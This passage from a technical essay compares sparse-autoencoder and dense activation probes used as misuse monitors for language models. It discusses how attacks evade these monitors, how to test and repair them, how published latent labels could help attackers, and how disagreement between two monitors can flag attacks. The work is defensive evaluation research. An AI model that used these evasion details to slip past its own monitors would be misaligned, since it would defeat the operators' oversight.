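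An SAE monitor may provide less of this obstruction than the 2019 networks did. Xiao and colleagues relied on applying the operation at every layer, so that one early change of winners would scramble all the later ones. A monitor that reads one SAE applies it once. Their proof that tiny changes alter the set of winners also does not seem to cover SAEs. Up to an unspecified constant, it requires more winners than inputs, whereas a typical SAE keeps 64 latents for several thousand coordinates. Huang and colleagues found that rewording a text does change the weaker latents, but this can stop the monitor from raising an alarm as easily as it can hinder an attacker.

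### What a fair test would need

Bailey and colleagues (2024) compared monitors directly on a small model in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*. The SAE-latent, SAE-probe, linear and nonlinear monitors each lost nearly all their recall (the share of bad cases caught), and the drop in task performance was largest for SAE-based probes.

Testing whether sparsity itself makes a difference requires keeping everything else the same. Researchers should train the monitors on the same labelled texts, using the same layer, tokens and pooling options. They should set the thresholds to give the same false positive rate on the same harmless texts, and keep them fixed once the attacks begin. Otherwise a dense probe that uses one token might lose to an SAE probe that uses a hundred, and the result would look like an advantage of sparsity.

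Even a well-matched sparse-feature monitor and dense probe differ in several ways, because an SAE discards information, adds a nonlinearity and limits the directions a probe can use. A few extra comparisons would help separate these effects.

| Comparison | Main difference it isolates |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on h and linear probe on ĥ | Information lost in the reconstruction error |
| Linear probe on ĥ and full SAE probe | Freedom to weight each latent separately |
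| Full SAE probe and k-sparse probe | Number of latents the probe can use |
| SAE probe and the same probe with a random encoder | What the SAE's training contributes |

Each monitor should then face an equally serious attack, with similar computing time and similar time spent adapting the attack to that monitor. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and concluded that adapting an attack can't be automated. A method developed for dense probes and run unchanged on an SAE probe would favour the SAE probe. Researchers should also report how the attack's success rate grows with effort. If it is still rising when the attack stops, the final figure is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

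Some simple checks can expose a weak attack. Evaluators should try inputs that evade one monitor on all the others and credit the adversary with the best result. An adapted attack that does worse than a transferred one, as on the two Llama models, needs more work before anyone reports its results as evidence of robustness. The same is true of a gradient-based attack that does worse than one that ignores gradients.

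The test also has to measure how useful the answers are to the adversary, so a vague or garbled harmful answer should count for less than a competent one. This could change the ranking. If two monitors miss attacks equally often, but the answers that get past one of them are much less useful, the adversary gains less against that monitor. Researchers should use more than one grader, since the three used by Saiyed and colleagues disagreed about whether the SAE had helped.

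A small sample can easily make one monitor look better when it isn't. With the 218 harmful requests in that study, a measured success rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 15% and 20%, researchers would need about 900 requests for each monitor, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same requests. False positive rates are uncertain too. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so two monitors that seem matched at 1% may differ by a factor of three.

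These ranges account only for the choice of texts. Retraining the same SAE or probe from a different random start can also change the result, so each type of monitor needs several training runs, ideally on more than one model.

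## What readable latents add to auditing and repair

When a monitor flags a harmless question or misses an attack, someone has to find the cause and fix it. A linear SAE probe's score is a sum with one term per active latent, and many latents have labels, so a reviewer can start by reading the terms. An operator might prefer such a monitor even if it were no harder to evade, provided the resulting repairs work and a dense probe can't be repaired just as easily.

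### From an alarm to a repair

Each latent contributes its value times its probe weight to the score. A hypothetical probe for cyberattack requests flags every text that scores above 0, including a system administrator's question about patching a server.

| Label of the latent | Contribution |
|---|---:|
| Attacks on networks | +0.9 |
| Passwords | +0.4 |
| Text that ends in a bracket | +1.1 |
| Installing updates | −0.6 |
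| Bias | −1.0 |
| Score | +0.8 |

The bracket latent looks spurious, and without it the score would be −0.3. The reviewer checks the label by adding and removing brackets in other texts and watching the latent. If the label is right, the reviewer sets the latent's weight to zero. This also lowers the score of every real attack that ends in a bracket, so the operator must recalibrate the threshold on the same harmless texts and count the misses on attacks not used in the repair. Retraining the remaining weights on the old data can make the monitor rely on brackets again, because other latents may also respond to them.

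After a missed attack, the reviewer looks for latents that should have fired, starting with those that contributed most to catching similar attacks. If one of them didn't fire, it may be too narrow, like the "living room" latent that never fired on French, or a more specific latent may have fired instead. The reviewer can then give weight to that latent, but if no latent responds to the concept, changing the weights can't help. If the expected latents did fire, the problem is in their weights, in the threshold, or in latents with negative weights that outweighed them.

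This breakdown works only for linear SAE probes. It doesn't work for the random forest that Goodfire chose for its SAE probes, because a random forest doesn't give each latent a fixed weight.

For a dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B, the same table would have 3,584 rows, none with a label. The reviewer has to work from texts instead, for example by scoring a large general collection and reading the texts with the highest scores, or by editing a false alarm until the score drops. Suppose this work leads to the same suspicion about brackets. The reviewer can write pairs of texts that differ only in a bracket, average the differences between their activations, scale the result to a length of 1, and call it r. The repaired probe is

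w′ = w − (w·r) r

After this repair, moving an activation along r no longer changes the score. The repair also discards any real evidence of harm along r, so the operator may prefer to add the pairs to the training data and retrain. Either way, a dense probe can be repaired without an SAE, but a sparse probe makes the suspect feature easier to find.

An SAE can also supply the direction to remove from a dense representation. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to identify a protected attribute, then removes the attribute with a projection built from their encoder weights. Switching off the latents and using the projection without interpolation both affected performance on the main task, but interpolating the encoder weights before computing the projection fully preserved it.

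### Errors that latents found in training data

Kantamneni and colleagues give the clearest examples of latents revealing faulty data. One of their 113 tasks used CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76, but many of the "grammatical" sentences on which it fired were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

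Logistic regression on the raw activations could also find the mislabelled sentences. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. The latent probably did best because its encoder was trained without the faulty labels. It was better at detecting labelling errors but not at classifying grammar overall, since all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels. For every three points the latent gained on the mislabelled quarter, it must therefore have lost about one point on the other three quarters.

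Another task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A latent with an AUROC of 0.82 fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a third task, a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78. If a misuse monitor relied on a cue like the full stop, an adversary could remove it without giving anything up.

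The researchers later found the punctuation cue without the SAE by running the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because sites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and examples for its latents. It may also help more when a dataset contains several cues. A dense probe combines them in one direction, so its highest-scoring texts may reveal only the strongest cue, while a sparse probe can show each one separately.

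Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to find formatting differences, such as closing brackets. They also thought they could have found these differences without SAEs, given more time.

### Removing a cue without new data

Repairing a classifier means finding an unwanted cue and then stopping the classifier from using it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called SHIFT for the second step. A person inspects the latents that influence the classifier, and the method switches off those the person judges irrelevant to the task. They tested it on short biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so a classifier could learn to recognise gender instead. SHIFT reduced the classifier's reliance on gender without any training examples that separated gender from profession.

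*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this test was too easy, because gender shows in individual words. In the post's experiment, deleting the gendered words before training gave a probe 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data from the start. The 3.7-point lead means little because the comparison used a single random seed, but this much simpler method clearly matched what SHIFT was meant to achieve.

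Marks conceded that the result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He still thinks the general argument is sound, which is that latents might help remove an unwanted cue when nobody can collect data that separate it from the target. For example, a model might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe. A commenter in the same discussion doubted that this would happen often, given how much effort people could put into creating such data. That seems right for most cues in a misuse monitor, since anyone can write harmless requests with brackets and harmful ones without.

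How cleanly a cue can be removed also depends on the SAE. The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark measures this by switching off the latents tied to a cue and testing the probe again without retraining it (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). *Aligned Training* (2026) used this benchmark to compare a new SAE training method with the standard one. On Pythia 160M, a small open model, the new method did better at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, standard training was slightly ahead up to about 110 active latents, then fell further behind as the number rose. A repair that works with one SAE may therefore remove too little or too much with another.

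### Human studies from 2021

The best evidence that sparsity helps people understand a classifier predates SAEs for language models. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaced the last layer of several trained networks with a sparse one. The image classifier then used about 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and its accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. The new layer used the network's existing features, so only the weights were sparse.

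Participants saw pictures of five features that the classifier used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. They then chose which of three images the classifier would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Reading only the largest weights of a dense layer can mislead a reviewer. The table shows the accuracy of a film-review classifier when it could use only some of its features. Random guessing gives about 50%.

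| Features used | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Five with the largest weights | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| All the others | 91.3% | 50.9% |

The five features that look most important in the dense layer contribute almost nothing to its accuracy. One of the three features with the largest weights for positive reviews responded to negative words.

Sparsity also made errors easier to trace. Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse image classifier's mistakes. But Wong and colleagues chose that feature separately for each mistake, so the figure measures how well a reviewer can locate errors. Permanently deleting the feature might cause new errors.

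The participants in these studies predicted and explained the behaviour of image classifiers. They did not repair a misuse monitor, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers afterwards.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In probing, a person checks whether a text contains a concept they have already named, whereas in discovery they start with only an outcome and look for concepts that predict it. Peng and colleagues classify the main negative results for SAEs as acting on known concepts and the most promising results as discovery.

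Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had them labelled. The labels gave more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or prompting a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. A similar study of the human ratings used to train chat models found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

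An unreliable latent does less damage in discovery than in monitoring because people can check the resulting hypothesis without it. They can label the texts for the concept directly and test whether the concept predicts the outcome. A latent that fires on only half of the texts containing its concept can still lead people to the right hypothesis, but a monitor that depended on it would miss the other half.

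Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts. If so, success at discovery matters less. Others point to recent cases where SAEs also did well on known concepts. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to cases like the one SHIFT addresses, where suitable data don't exist.

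For misuse monitoring, the distinction suggests using latents to design and check a dense monitor. The operator compares the latents on attacks that the dense probe caught with those on attacks it missed. A latent that differs between the two groups may indicate a topic, style or formatting cue that influences the probe. People then write texts that isolate the cue, measure how the probe's score changes, and add the texts to its training data if the cue does affect the score. The SAE does not run in the finished monitor, so its lost information and unstable latents can't affect the score, but they can cause the reviewer to overlook a weakness or pursue a false lead.

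Wong and colleagues did something similar with a classifier for toxic comments. Its developers had trained it to stop treating words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. The sparse version showed that the classifier now treated these words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment made the sparse version label it non-toxic 74.4% of the time. Reading the sparse version had thus exposed an edit that also worked on the ordinary dense version 62.2% of the time, although the dense version's weights gave little hint of the problem.

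That result makes the approach plausible for activation monitors. A further experiment would have to measure whether a dense probe repaired with the help of latents becomes harder to evade, since closing one gap may leave many others.

### Wrong labels and public dictionaries

A latent's automatic label can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who trusted that label would remove the probe's best latent as spurious. A label can also correctly describe the texts on which a latent fires without showing which texts it misses, as with the 82 well-labelled latents that failed to fire on at least half of new examples. Testing the latent on texts easily catches both errors, but the extra step makes labels less convenient.

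The danger of a public dictionary is mostly theoretical so far. If an operator uses a published SAE for an open model, an adversary can look up the latents that seem relevant to misuse and test wordings on a private copy without querying the operator. Publication also helps defenders, because outside researchers can check the labels and report latents that fail.

Two experiments come close to measuring how much readable latents help an attacker. Li and colleagues picked clearly labelled latents from Neuronpedia and switched them off by changing one token, so published latents can be targeted. But they didn't compare this with an attack by someone who lacked the labels. Wong and colleagues used readable features to swap words in film reviews, which changed the sparse classifier's output 73.1% of the time and the dense one's 52.2%. These changes aren't evasions, and so don't show that readability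 helps an attacker, because the swaps reversed the meaning (for example, from "likable" to "irritating") and the output should have changed.

An operator can train a private SAE and keep its labels secret so that adversaries can't simply look them up. But an adversary with the same open model can train another SAE and look for similar weaknesses. A dense probe doesn't remove the risk either, since the toxic-comment example shows that a cue found in a sparse classifier can work against a dense one.

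### When two monitors disagree

An operator who runs a dense probe and an SAE probe side by side can use their disagreements to decide what to review. If only the dense probe flags a text, the SAE may lack a relevant latent. If only the SAE probe flags it, the dense probe's training data may have a gap, or a latent may have misfired. Reviewing these cases helps with repair, but it adds no detections if the operator already flags every text that either probe flags.

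Disagreement between monitors might also reveal an attack aimed at one of them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with classifiers that read text instead of activations. An automated attack had added suffixes to 22 harmful prompts so that DeBERTa, a small classifier, rated them as safe. Leong placed these prompts after a series of harmless ones and checked whether the scores of DeBERTa and other classifiers shifted. For Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, the test detected a shift in 14 of 40 runs, each time towards "unsafe". For DeBERTa, it detected no shift in 38 of 40 runs.

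Llama Guard's average score was 0.78 on the attacked prompts and 0.05 on harmless ones. This does not show that the suffixes raised the score, because harmful prompts would normally score higher than harmless ones even without a suffix. The attack therefore may not have moved the two classifiers in opposite directions. In a separate test of 50 successful attacks on DeBERTa, Llama Guard's score sometimes fell, for instance from about 0.99 to 0.81, but never below its threshold. The attack probably failed to transfer to Llama Guard rather than raising its score. The 40 runs reused the same 22 texts, so 14 of 40 does not estimate how often the method would detect new attacks.

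A larger experiment gives better support for disagreement as a warning sign. Of 100 attacked prompts, 49 scored below DeBERTa's threshold. Leong's rule raised an alarm when the gap between two classifiers' scores was larger than 95% of the gaps on clean texts. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, the rule caught 37 of the 49. Random suffixes of the same length triggered only 6 alarms in 49, so gibberish alone does not explain the alarms. With another small classifier of the same architecture as DeBERTa in place of Llama Guard, the rule caught 46.

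All these attacks ignored the second classifier. When Leong gave the attacker full access to two versions of one classifier, saved at different stages of training, 11 of 20 prompts ended up below both thresholds. Some had started below one threshold. Of the 13 prompts that both versions first rated as unsafe, the attack succeeded on 6. Leong notes that a flaw in how the attack combined the two models may have weakened it. An attacker who also tried to keep the two scores close together failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of versions but only 3 of 10 with another.

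An adversary who knows both monitors can search for a text that scores low on each. Two low scores are therefore weak evidence of safety against such an adversary, even if conflicting scores are good evidence of a less informed attack.

A dense probe and an SAE probe may offer less protection than two separate classifiers because both read the same activation. Suppose both probes are linear near that activation and have the same margin. The earlier formula for several latents then applies with k = 2. To evade both probes, the adversary has to move the activation 41% further than to evade one if the probes' directions are at right angles, but only 5% further if the cosine between them is 0.8.
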